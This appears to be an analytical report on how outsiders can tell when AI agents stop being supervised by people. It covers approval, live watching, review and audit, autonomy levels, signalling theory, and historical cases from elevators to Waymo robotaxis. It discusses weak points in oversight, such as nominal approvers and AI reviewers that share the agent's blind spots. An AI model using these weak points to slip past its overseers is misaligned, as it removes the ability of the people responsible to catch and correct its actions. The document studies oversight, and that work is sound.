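# Signposts That AI Agents Are Moving from Supervised to Unsupervised Operation

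## What unsupervised operation means and what makes a signpost informative

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a refund letter, an agent can also send it and pay the refund. Companies sell agents for programming, customer service, office paperwork and web browsing, and most of these products are new. Of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

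An agent is supervised when a person approves its actions beforehand, watches them as they happen, or checks the result before it takes effect. It is unsupervised when nobody does any of these in time to stop its actions. An agent that needs a full-time checker saves buyers little, so vendors have a motive to claim unsupervised operation before they have it. Outsiders can seldom see how agents are supervised, but they can look for signposts, which are observable changes that are more likely if people are leaving agents unsupervised than if they are not.

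### Four forms of human oversight

When an agent needs approval before an action, it waits until a person agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such a person a gate. Under live watching, the agent carries on by default, and a person who sees trouble can stop it. Baum and Laux call this a switch. They rightly criticize an influential scale of automation from 2000 for treating the change from gate to switch as just another step, from level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) to level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto). The practical difference is large, because a distracted person holds up the work at a gate but lets everything through at a switch.

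Checking before the result takes effect means that a person reviews the agent's work after it is finished but before it has consequences. For example, a programmer reads the agent's code before it is added to the live product, or a clerk releases the day's payments in one batch each evening. The check may come hours after the agent's work, but for Baum and Laux this delay doesn't matter as long as a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

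An agent is unsupervised if people only audit it afterwards, reading logs or samples once its actions have taken effect. Such an audit can change how the agent behaves later. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) contrast a system designer who tracks a model's drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it with a radiologist who corrects one patient's report. But an audit cannot recall a payment, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) holds that irreversible actions require some means of real-time intervention.

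Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the authors also work. Besides monitoring the agent and reviewing its work later, the developers set limits and planned the work with it before it started. These limits narrow what the agent may do, but they don't ensure that anyone is watching while it acts.

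People can drop any one of the four forms of supervision and keep the rest. Experienced users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, gave up approval but kept watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, while the share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%. A user who leaves an agent running in the background and returns only to answer its requests keeps approval but gives up watching. A customer-service team can let replies go out unread while a supervisor keeps a stop button and a manager reads a sample each week. Audit can easily lapse unnoticed when someone clicks "approve" on every action but nobody opens the log.

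The products show the same mixture. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four that run autonomously. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a rate limit. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, turns approval on by default but lets automatically triggered agents run in the background without it. It is also one of the four with no documented way to pause or stop it.

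The phrase "a human in the loop" conveys very little unless we know which form of oversight it refers to, and even then the oversight may be nominal. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without judgment is not an overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that such a person can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

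Machine review, in which a second AI system rather than a person decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, is a further complication. Anthropic, for example, replaced permission prompts in Claude Code with automatic checks in 2026. Human approval ends at that point, but the reviewing system can still block actions. How well it does this is an empirical question. Dhanorkar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that automated checks, including agents that judge other agents, cover only the scenarios and incentives their designers built in. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined also run on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a reviewer may well miss the same problems as the agent it reviews. Readers will overstate the change if they take "no person approved this" to mean that nothing checked the action, and will miss the change if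 they take "every action is reviewed" to mean that a person reviews it.

### The five user roles

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea machines to the car industry's levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role.

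| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only to blockers: a failure, a missing password, an action that needs consent |
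| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The cases that follow all concern the step from approver (level 4) to observer (level 5), which does not coincide exactly with the start of unsupervised operation. An approver signs off only on consequential actions, so an agent's routine actions may already take effect at level 4 with nobody watching. At level 5, an agent is still supervised if an observer follows its log live and is ready to switch it off. The product's design does not show whether anyone is doing this, because it varies between workplaces and from day to day. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent with a machine approver can stay at level 4 even though no person approves anything.

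Rival scales measure other things and rate the same product differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they grade the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. It repeats an earlier judgment that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although Staufer and colleagues, using the five user roles, had already placed some browser agents and business agents at level 5. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of the program's course the model controls, and its top level is a system that writes and runs new code. A coding agent could come close to that level while a programmer approves every command it issues. The paper's argument that risk grows as users cede control is serious, but the user's role is a better measure of whether a person is still present.

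### Ability, permission and practice

What an agent can do, what people permit it to do and what they actually leave it to do often differ.

Ability is the best documented of them, because benchmarks measure it. In late 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's records from around the same time, the median turn in Claude Code (from when the agent starts work to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need while Anthropic's is the time the agent took, and a fast model may do five hours of human work in much less. Still, Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that users gave the models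 less autonomy than they could handle. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models' abilities.

Settings, access rights and program code determine what an agent is permitted to do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to score an agent from its code, without running it, by its possible impact and the oversight built in. This is cheap and safe, but it establishes only what the program allows. A company can give an agent the right to delete customer records and still have somebody watch each deletion.

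Practice is the hardest to observe, even for the company that runs the model. Anthropic classified almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. The share of calls with some human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude did the classifying and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds. But they could also be too low, because customers may have staff who review the output later, where Anthropic can't see it. Outsiders who have only a product page can see far less, so they need indirect evidence and a way to weigh it.

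### How far a signpost should move belief

A signpost's strength is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if the shift to unsupervised operation is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the shift is not real. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless, however striking it looks. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(sign if real) / P(sign if not real)

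Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain company has stopped supervising its agents, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The company then issues a press release about its "fully autonomous" agents. The probability of such a release might be 0.8 if the company has stopped supervising them and 0.6 if it has not, since the claim is useful marketing either way. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.33, raises them to 0.57, so the observer should now put the chance at about 36%.

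Now suppose the company had instead done something expensive, such as promising to cover customers' losses from the agent's mistakes. Many companies with truly unsupervised agents would not go that far, so the probability of such a promise is only 0.4 if the shift is real and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 8, which raises the odds to 3.43 and belief in the shift from 30% to about 77%.

The expensive act is strong evidence only because companies whose claim is false rarely take it. Companies whose claim is true are only half as likely to take it as to issue a press release, so its absence can be weak evidence. With the same numbers, the probability that a company's claim is true drops from 30% to about 18% if it issues no press release, but only to about 21% if it never takes the expensive act.

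Another mistake is to count repeated evidence as if it were independent. Ten press releases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise an observer's estimate from 30% to 88% if they were independent. But the same commercial motive produced all ten, so the releases after the first add almost no evidence.

These probabilities are invented, and for real cases they are very uncertain. The exercise is useful mainly because it requires estimating the second number, how often the sign would appear anyway. It also helps to distinguish an indicator from an indication, terms that the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows from intelligence analysis. An indicator is a pattern that would be informative if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The ratio describes how informative an indicator would be, but people should update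 their beliefs only when there is an indication.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have explained in detail why some acts are rare among people whose claims are false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. One group of applicants produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not study for the higher wage if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which requires a threshold above 1. The more productive will study if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1, which requires a threshold below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

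A signal distinguishes between the groups only if it costs them different amounts, however expensive it is. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts Spence's signals with "burned money", spending that costs every sender the same whatever the truth. A lavish launch event for an AI agent is close to burned money, since it shows only that the company has a budget.

A guarantee is a better signpost, but it does much less to separate unsupervised agents from supervised ones than to separate reliable services from unreliable ones. Suppose a vendor pays customers $100 for every task its agent gets wrong, and can charge $5 more per task because of that promise. If the agent errs once in a hundred tasks, the guarantee costs $1 a task and the vendor keeps $4. If it errs once in ten, the guarantee costs $10 and the vendor loses $5 a task. But a third vendor, whose agent also errs once in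 ten, could pay people $2 a task to catch the mistakes and still come out $3 ahead. Spence made the general point that the cost of a signal can track one kind of ability and not another, so the same signal may work for some jobs and fail for others.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this theory to AI. It focuses mainly on how governments can avoid misreading each other, though one of its three case studies covers companies releasing language models. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender failed to follow through. It lists four mechanisms, which are tying hands (making a public commitment), sunk costs (incurred at the outset, such as spending on test facilities), installment costs (incurred in the future, such as continuing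 verification) and reducible costs (incurred up front but offset over time by later conduct).

These mechanisms differ widely in how well they support the claim that nobody supervises an agent. A test facility costs about the same whether or not people still check the agent's work, so it is close to burned money. A tied-hands commitment carries a penalty only if somebody catches the breach. Recurring payments that grow with every failure best distinguish unsupervised agents from supervised ones, subject to the problem of the third vendor.

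CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional. This often makes them more informative as signposts. For example, an insurer that refuses to cover AI errors is protecting its own money and has no interest in impressing the agent's buyers.

At the other extreme are claims that are about as easy to make when false as when true. Such claims can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who passes a free message to a receiver, who then makes a decision affecting both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the message becomes more informative as their preferences become more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides have common interests, but it conveys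 no information in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Prospective buyers should discount a vendor's claims of full autonomy, because the vendor wants the sale whether or not they are true. A warning in the same vendor's technical manual that existing customers should keep a person on certain tasks is just as easy to write, but it deserves more trust because both sides lose if a customer relies on the agent too much. A company's admission that its staff still check the results deserves even more trust, because the company gives up its best selling point by making it.

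### Four questions for every case

Spence's condition, in plain words, concerns who bears the loss if a claim is false. If whoever makes the claim loses nothing, the reader has to consider whether speaker and listener want the same thing. A vendor has risked nothing if the customer alone bears the loss, however large the damage.

A signpost is more informative if an outsider can check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the theory of communication. In one, senders can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. In the other, they can lie freely. Most statements about AI agents are closer to the second extreme. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. They worked from public documents and ran no tests of their own. When they wrote to the developers,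 they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

A signpost is more informative when the change it tracks is hard to reverse quietly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, identifies a weakness in standard signalling models, which assume that the sender's character stays fixed. Governments change their personnel and their views, so a signal that was sincere when sent can mislead later. Companies change in the same ways, but faster. A manager can turn off human approval in January and restore it in March without anyone outside the company hearing of either change. Disbanding a review team or rebuilding a product without controls for a human operator takes longer to undo and tends to leave traces.

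*Could hidden human work produce the same appearance?* Remote workers may be finishing tasks the machine could not, as they did for the restaurant-technology company Presto. Where that is feasible and cheap, the sign is more likely to appear without the shift. If that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.2 in the example of the expensive act, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the observer who started at 30% ends at about 46% instead of 77%.

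## Elevators, metro trains and ship engine rooms: how attendants were removed

Historians and regulators have recorded when and how several older machines went from attended to unattended operation. Elevators lost their operators, a growing share of metro trains lost their drivers, and many cargo ships no longer have an engineer on watch beside the engine. Airliners lost only the third member of the cockpit crew, but the dispute over removing that person produced unusually detailed public evidence on whether the position was still needed.

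### Elevators

An early elevator operator stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors and chose which calls to answer. Engineers automated these jobs one at a time, starting with the doors. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* credits Albert Betteley with patenting the first door interlock in 1859. His device kept the car from moving while its door was open by gripping the rope that controlled it. The interlock described in Gray's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety* also kept the landing door shut unless the car was behind it. Both precautions had previously depended on the operator's attention.

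Push buttons came next. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* traces them to John Clark, a Boston engineer who applied for a patent in 1886. Passengers in his design had to hold the button down for the whole ride. By 1891 Andrew Coyle had a design that needed only one push, and in 1894 Cyprien Mailloux designed controls for "unskilled persons" in private houses. Mailloux later added a notice for each landing, warning that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed.

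By the early 1900s, people were riding elevators alone in houses and small apartment buildings. Busy buildings kept their operators because the push-button car answered only one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. Patents of 1903 and 1913 dealt with levelling, first by switching to a slow motor near the landing and then by making the car inch back if it overshot. In 1925 a team at the elevator company Otis solved the problem of answering one call at a time with "collective control", in which the car stored every call and picked up all the passengers going its way.

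The Otis team filed one version of its elevator controls in February 1925 and another in May. The February panel was designed for an operator, with a starting lever, a slow-speed switch and a handwheel for reversing the car. According to Elevator World, the May panel had only floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch, and a sensor under the floor detected whether anyone was aboard. Owners had a clear motive to choose the second version, since operators for two elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year, according to a 1927 Otis paper.

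Passengers in these cars still had to open and close the doors themselves. Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, suspects that the power doors of the time seemed unsafe without an operator. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers patented a safeguard that used a light beam across the doorway to keep the door from closing on anyone who interrupted it. This completed the main parts needed for an elevator that the public could use without an operator.

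The public took much longer to accept elevators without operators. When passengers met the first ones, around 1900, they walked in and then walked out again to find the operator, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). Building owners kept operators on automatic elevators partly to reassure people, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*. In 1945 New York's operators went on strike, which cost $100 million in lost taxes by New Hampshire Public Radio's account. The strike gave owners another reason to want elevators without operators, but the job disappeared gradually. In November 1963 the president of the operators' union said that New York had 10,000 operators, down from 35,000 in 1950, and that he expected the job to disappear within a decade. Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), which reports his figures, adds that some young women still refused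 to board an empty car.

For decades, an operator in the car was weak evidence that the elevator needed one. A car without an operator could also mislead, because some buildings in the 1920s had "dual control", with a switch that let an operator run the car in the rush hours and passengers run it in between. A panel with no starting lever was better evidence that passengers ran the car, because the owner could not quietly put an operator back in charge of it.

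### Metro trains

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4 under an international standard. The grades describe what staff do on the train. They do not cover the control room, where people watch the line at every grade.

| Grade | How the train runs | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver drives by sight, with no automatic protection | Driver |
| 1 | The driver drives; equipment can brake a train that goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Driver |
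| 2 | The train accelerates and stops by itself; the driver works the doors and handles faults | Driver |
| 3 | The train drives itself; an attendant works the doors and can drive in an emergency | Attendant |
| 4 | The train runs, opens its doors and deals with routine faults automatically | None required |

London's Victoria line reached grade 2 in 1968, after a trial on part of the Central line that began in 1964. Coils on the train picked up two kinds of signal from the running rails. One was a continuous safety signal, and if it failed, a valve opened and stopped the train. The other carried commands to start, stop or change speed. London Transport kept the driver in the cab as a "train operator" and moved the door controls there. The Underground now drives trains automatically on eight lines, still with an operator on each train.

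Kobe's Port Island Line opened without drivers in 1981, and the Lille metro followed in 1983. London had automated the hard part of driving 13 years before the Kobe line opened. Kobe and Lille added a way to do the rest of the driver's job, above all keeping people away from moving trains, which both lines did with doors along the platform edge. Because both lines were new, no drivers lost their jobs and no passengers had ever seen a driver there.

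Growth since then was slow at first and then very fast. Only 13 cities had a grade 4 line in 2000. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counted 64 such lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with 1,026 km of route. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) put the total at 2,279 km in 60 cities at the end of 2023, when 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, or roughly 116, were unattended.

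That is the latest full world count, and it is badly out of date. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026, Xinhua) reports, from the Chinese metro association's figures, that China alone had 1,925 km at grade 4 on 30 June 2026. A 2026 study by the operator RATP Dev, summarised in Railway Pro's *Study*, still gave a world total of "over 2,300 km", which is almost certainly too low. People also use the label "fully automatic" loosely. The Chinese association applies it to 71 lines totalling 2,074 km, about 150 km of which does not run at grade 4.

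Old lines are harder to automate because the operator has to add everything that Kobe and Lille built in from the start while keeping the line open. It needs new signalling, trains that can run without anyone in the cab, and barriers on platforms that weren't designed to carry them. Replacing trains early is expensive, so conversion usually waits until the old ones wear out. Community of Metros' *Research*, which covers Madrid's conversion of its Line 6, lists staffing and emergency management alongside platform doors. RATP Dev likewise found that automating an existing line changes jobs and how work is organised, as well as the equipment. UITP names Paris and Nuremberg as the pioneers of conversion in the 2010s, some 30 years after Kobe.

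A grade 4 rating means that a train system is built to run without staff on board, but it does not prove that the trains are empty of staff. Tianjin opened its Line 8 as a "fully driverless" grade 4 line on 28 November 2026, yet an opening-day photograph in Xinhua's *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows a staff member in the driver's cab, monitoring the train as it runs. This is sensible on a new line, and the staff member may be gone in a few months.

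### Ship engine rooms

A ship's engineer on watch used to stand among the machinery and notice trouble by its sound, smell or heat. In October 1971 the United Nations' shipping body, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), set out what should replace those senses. Its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) calls an engine room unattended when the watchkeeper has been moved to where he can no longer see, smell, touch or hear danger directly, and alarms, controls and instruments compensate for his absence. An engine room can therefore count as unattended even with an engineer in a control room next door, unless he has a proper view of the machinery and somebody inspects it at reasonable intervals.

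The requirements address engine-room hazards that can destroy a ship, namely fire and flooding. Fire detectors must check themselves for faults and sound an alarm both on the bridge and where a responsible engineer will hear it. Alarms must also warn of water collecting in the bilges, the lowest part of the hull, and the wells there must hold more than the drainage expected in the longest unattended period. A pump that starts automatically can hide a leak by keeping up with it, so the crew must be able to tell when the pump is running more often than it should.

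Some faults cannot wait for a person, so the plant must shut down the affected part by itself if, for example, an engine loses its lubricating oil or a boiler runs low on water. The bridge must be able to override the main engine's automatic stop, because losing power near rocks may be worse than damaging the engine. If the only running generator fails, a standby must start and connect itself. When an alarm reaches the bridge, the officer there must be able to see whether somebody has accepted it and is dealing with the fault.

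Before approval, the ship runs for a time with its engine room attended, until the authorities of the country where it is registered are satisfied that the essential equipment is reliable and likely to stay so. Even after approval, it must carry enough crew to staff the engine room again if an essential alarm or control fails. IMO's text was only a recommendation. Binding international rules on periodically unattended engine rooms took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984). The circular also shows that the Coast Guard had guidance on automated engine plants as early as 1969.

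Private bodies called classification societies do much of the inspecting. They write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. A society adds a notation to the ship's class, such as E0 at Norway-based DNV, to record that the engine room is fit to run unattended. The ship must keep qualifying for the notation. The Dutch government requires crews to test the equipment every four months and keep the evidence on board. According to DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces*, the surveyor reviews dated records of these tests at the annual survey, especially those for faults that should trigger a shutdown.

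Insurers care about class because they cannot inspect every engine room. Standard hull insurance ends if the ship loses its class, so an owner who neglects the society's rules risks losing insurance as well as a notation. The society does not take over the risk, though. The Croatian Register of Shipping's *Rules for the classification of ships, Part 13, Automation* (2025) states that a class certificate does not guarantee safety and shows only that the vessel complies with the society's rules. The owner also pays the society, which is an obvious weakness.

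This is an early case of an outside party certifying that a machine can run without an attendant. The notation is a good signpost because an owner who intends to keep an engineer on watch all night has little reason to buy the extra detectors and pay for their yearly survey. But it is evidence only that the ship may run without a watch, and a cautious chief engineer can keep the watch going even on a ship with a perfect record. An engineer also remains responsible at night, but he is on call and checks the machinery when the alarm system alerts him.

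### The third seat in the cockpit

Airliners of the 1950s and early 1960s usually carried a flight engineer behind the two pilots. Smaller jets designed for two pilots, such as the DC-9 and the BAC-111, entered US service in the mid-1960s, and pilots' unions resisted them. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 but had to fly the type with three-person crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The title of the government's history of the dispute, *The third man* (Komons, 1987), dates it from 1947 to 1981.

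In August 1980, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected strongly. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force with a 120-day deadline. John McLucas chaired it, and the other two members came from NASA and the Air Force.

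ALPA argued that a third person gave an extra margin of safety when the workload was high, when a pilot fell ill, or when another aircraft came too close and the third person might spot it. It did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. ALPA also criticised the FAA's tests for using test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and for leaving out mental workload. The manufacturers and most airlines replied that a third person with too little to do would be bored and might distract the other two.

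The task force examined 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. In 74 of them, investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, give these rates:

| Accident rate | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
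| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The first row shows the only statistically significant difference of the four. It favours the smaller crew, but mostly because of injuries on Boeing 747s that were caused by turbulence rather than crew size. The last row favours three by a wide margin, but there were so few accidents that the difference could be due to chance. The task force preferred rates per departure, since most accidents happen near airports. Some airlines flew the 737 with two people and some with three, which gave the task force something close to a natural experiment, and it found no significant difference between them.

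Other records were mixed. Three-person crews reported more near collisions per flight. Two-person crews probably reported more deviations from their assigned altitude, though these reports were voluntary and often omitted crew size. In near collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member spotted it first in 37% of cases. ALPA could fairly cite that figure, but it doesn't show how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later.

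On 2 July 1981 the task force concluded unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with a crew of two and that safety did not justify a third member. It called the records of two-person and three-person crews "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that aircraft with crews of two were "at least as safe". That inference goes a little beyond the data. More than 19 million departures with crews of two were enough to rule out a large difference, but not a modest one in either direction. The decision therefore rested partly on who had the burden of proof, and the task force in effect asked the union to show that the third person helped.

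McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that the union cared only about jobs, or the airlines only about profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. ALPA writes in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it gave way only after rigorous testing had proved the two-person crew safe. Unlike the elevator, the cockpit never became unattended, and the union now defends two pilots as the minimum. In *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*, it uses much the same arguments about workload and human senses that it once used for three.

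### What changed first and what changed last

| Machine | First change | Last change | Time taken | Most telling sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Door interlock (1859), push button (1886) | Operators' jobs in busy buildings (mostly 1950 to 1963) | About 75 years from the push button | A car with no operator's controls |
| Metro train | Automatic driving with a driver aboard (1968) | Staffing of old lines (from the 2010s) | 13 years on new lines, over 40 on old ones | Daily service with nobody in front |
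| Ship engine room | Automatic controls and alarms (1960s) | Binding international rules (1984) | 13 years from recommendation to rule | A class notation and no night watch |
| Airliner cockpit | Jets designed for two (mid-1960s) | The dispute over crew size on US airlines (1981) | About 15 years | A cockpit with no engineer's station |

In every case the technology came first, and it usually worked for years before the person left. The reasons for the delay varied. For elevators, the change depended on passengers and owners, and no single authority decided the matter. In cockpits, a labour dispute delayed it. On ships the change was fairly steady, perhaps because engineers did not want to stand in a hot engine room at night and because the IMO had written down what an owner must do to be allowed to leave the room unattended.

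New installations also changed much sooner than old ones. If AI agents follow the same pattern, companies will first leave them unsupervised in work that no employee did before, where there is no job to cut or old procedure to rebuild. Someone who watches only established departments could miss the start of the change.

However, the comparison with general-purpose agents fails in several places. An elevator does one thing in a closed shaft, so an engineer could list nearly everything that might go wrong and build a safety device for each item. IMO's list for a whole engine room takes about ten pages. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with access to a company's email and customer database, because deleting a thousand records is right in one task and disastrous in another. Even robotaxis, which also do a single job, share the street with other people, whereas metro tracks are closed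 to the public.

Stopping is also a much better remedy for an elevator than for an AI agent. A halted elevator is a nuisance, but an agent that halts halfway through the month's payments leaves some suppliers unpaid, and someone has to work out which. Evidence about agents also goes out of date faster. The 1981 task force could draw on more than 14 years of flights in much the same aircraft, whereas an AI company may replace the model inside an agent several times in a year. A good record with the old model is only partial evidence about the new one.

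An attendant had to be in the elevator car, the train cab or the engine room to do the job, so anyone who looked inside could tell whether he was there. Supervision of an AI agent is harder to observe, because a person can do it from another country, through a screen that the customer never sees.

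## Waymo's robotaxis: removing the safety driver

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. For years its cars carried a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who watched the road and could take over. Today most of its passengers ride with nobody in that seat. Outsiders could follow the change through the companies' reports of how often safety drivers took over, whether anyone sat in the driver's seat, and records of the damage the cars did after the safety drivers were removed.

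### Miles per disengagement

California began regulating tests of self-driving cars in 2014. Companies had to report their "disengagements" each year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement occurred when a car's automatic driving ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Companies also reported the cause of each disengagement, the type of road and the miles each car had driven. Journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

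Each company decided which interventions to count. When a test driver grabbed the wheel near a cyclist, someone at the company had to judge whether safety had required it or the driver was just being careful. Even the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not stick to the wording of its own rule. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the DMV later dropped the reports, describes them as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". That is much wider than the rule's text, so two honest companies could have submitted very different numbers for the same driving.

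Automotive Fleet quotes Google as saying that one type of disengagement fell from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. Much of that gain was probably real, but a company can also get a better figure by testing on easier roads. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in the city. If it drives a larger share of its miles on freeways the next year, its overall figure will improve even if its software does not change.

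| | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2 + 80 = 82 | 1,220 |
| Year 2 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 3,571 |

The headline figure almost triples because the company moved its cars to the freeway. Even if the software had become 50% worse on both kinds of road, the figure would nearly double, to 2,381 miles per disengagement. With the software unchanged, the company could report 7,143 miles by deciding that half of the 28 disengagements were only precautionary and not counting them.

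Any intervention rate has these weaknesses, including the rates that AI companies publish for coding agents. The rate falls when the machine improves, but also when the work gets easier, the definition narrows, or the supervisor stops paying attention. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of task, under a fixed definition, corrects for easier work and narrower definitions, but not for inattentive supervisors.

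For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what each car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over, and added the simulated collisions to the real ones. This is a better measure than a raw count of takeovers because it ignores the harmless ones. But the result depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, and Waymo warns in the paper that valid comparisons with human collision rates are very hard to make.

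The old reports also had a gap because they covered only testing. A company no longer had to report disengagements on trips it made under a deployment permit, which is the permit for a commercial service, so the public lost this information when it most needed to know how the cars were performing.

California replaced the reports on 28 April 2026, when its DMV adopted the regulations announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the new measures. Companies must now report their total miles, system failures in which a test driver took over, and each "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing they must also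 report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared, for half a second or longer, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

A company has little discretion in deciding whether a car crossed a braking threshold. It has more discretion with system failures, because it must decide whether the software malfunctioned or the driver was cautious. The immobilization count is useful because it also covers commercial service, but it excludes cars that get stuck and then drive on after receiving guidance from a remote worker.

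### The empty driver's seat

Waymo took the driver out one place and one group of riders at a time.

| Date | Step | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Cars near Phoenix run with the driver's seat empty and, at first, an employee in the back | Arizona required no special permit |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides near Phoenix to the public | A written statement to the state that the cars met its conditions |
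| March 2022 | Staff take driverless rides in San Francisco | A DMV permit to test without a driver |
| August 2023 | Waymo may sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour | A DMV deployment permit and approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) |

Until 2026, California's DMV set no minimum mileage for moving from one permit to the next. For ordinary cars, a manufacturer must now log 50,000 test miles with a driver aboard before it can apply to remove the driver. According to the Assembly's briefing, six companies have received permits to test without a driver, and of these only Waymo now holds a deployment permit.

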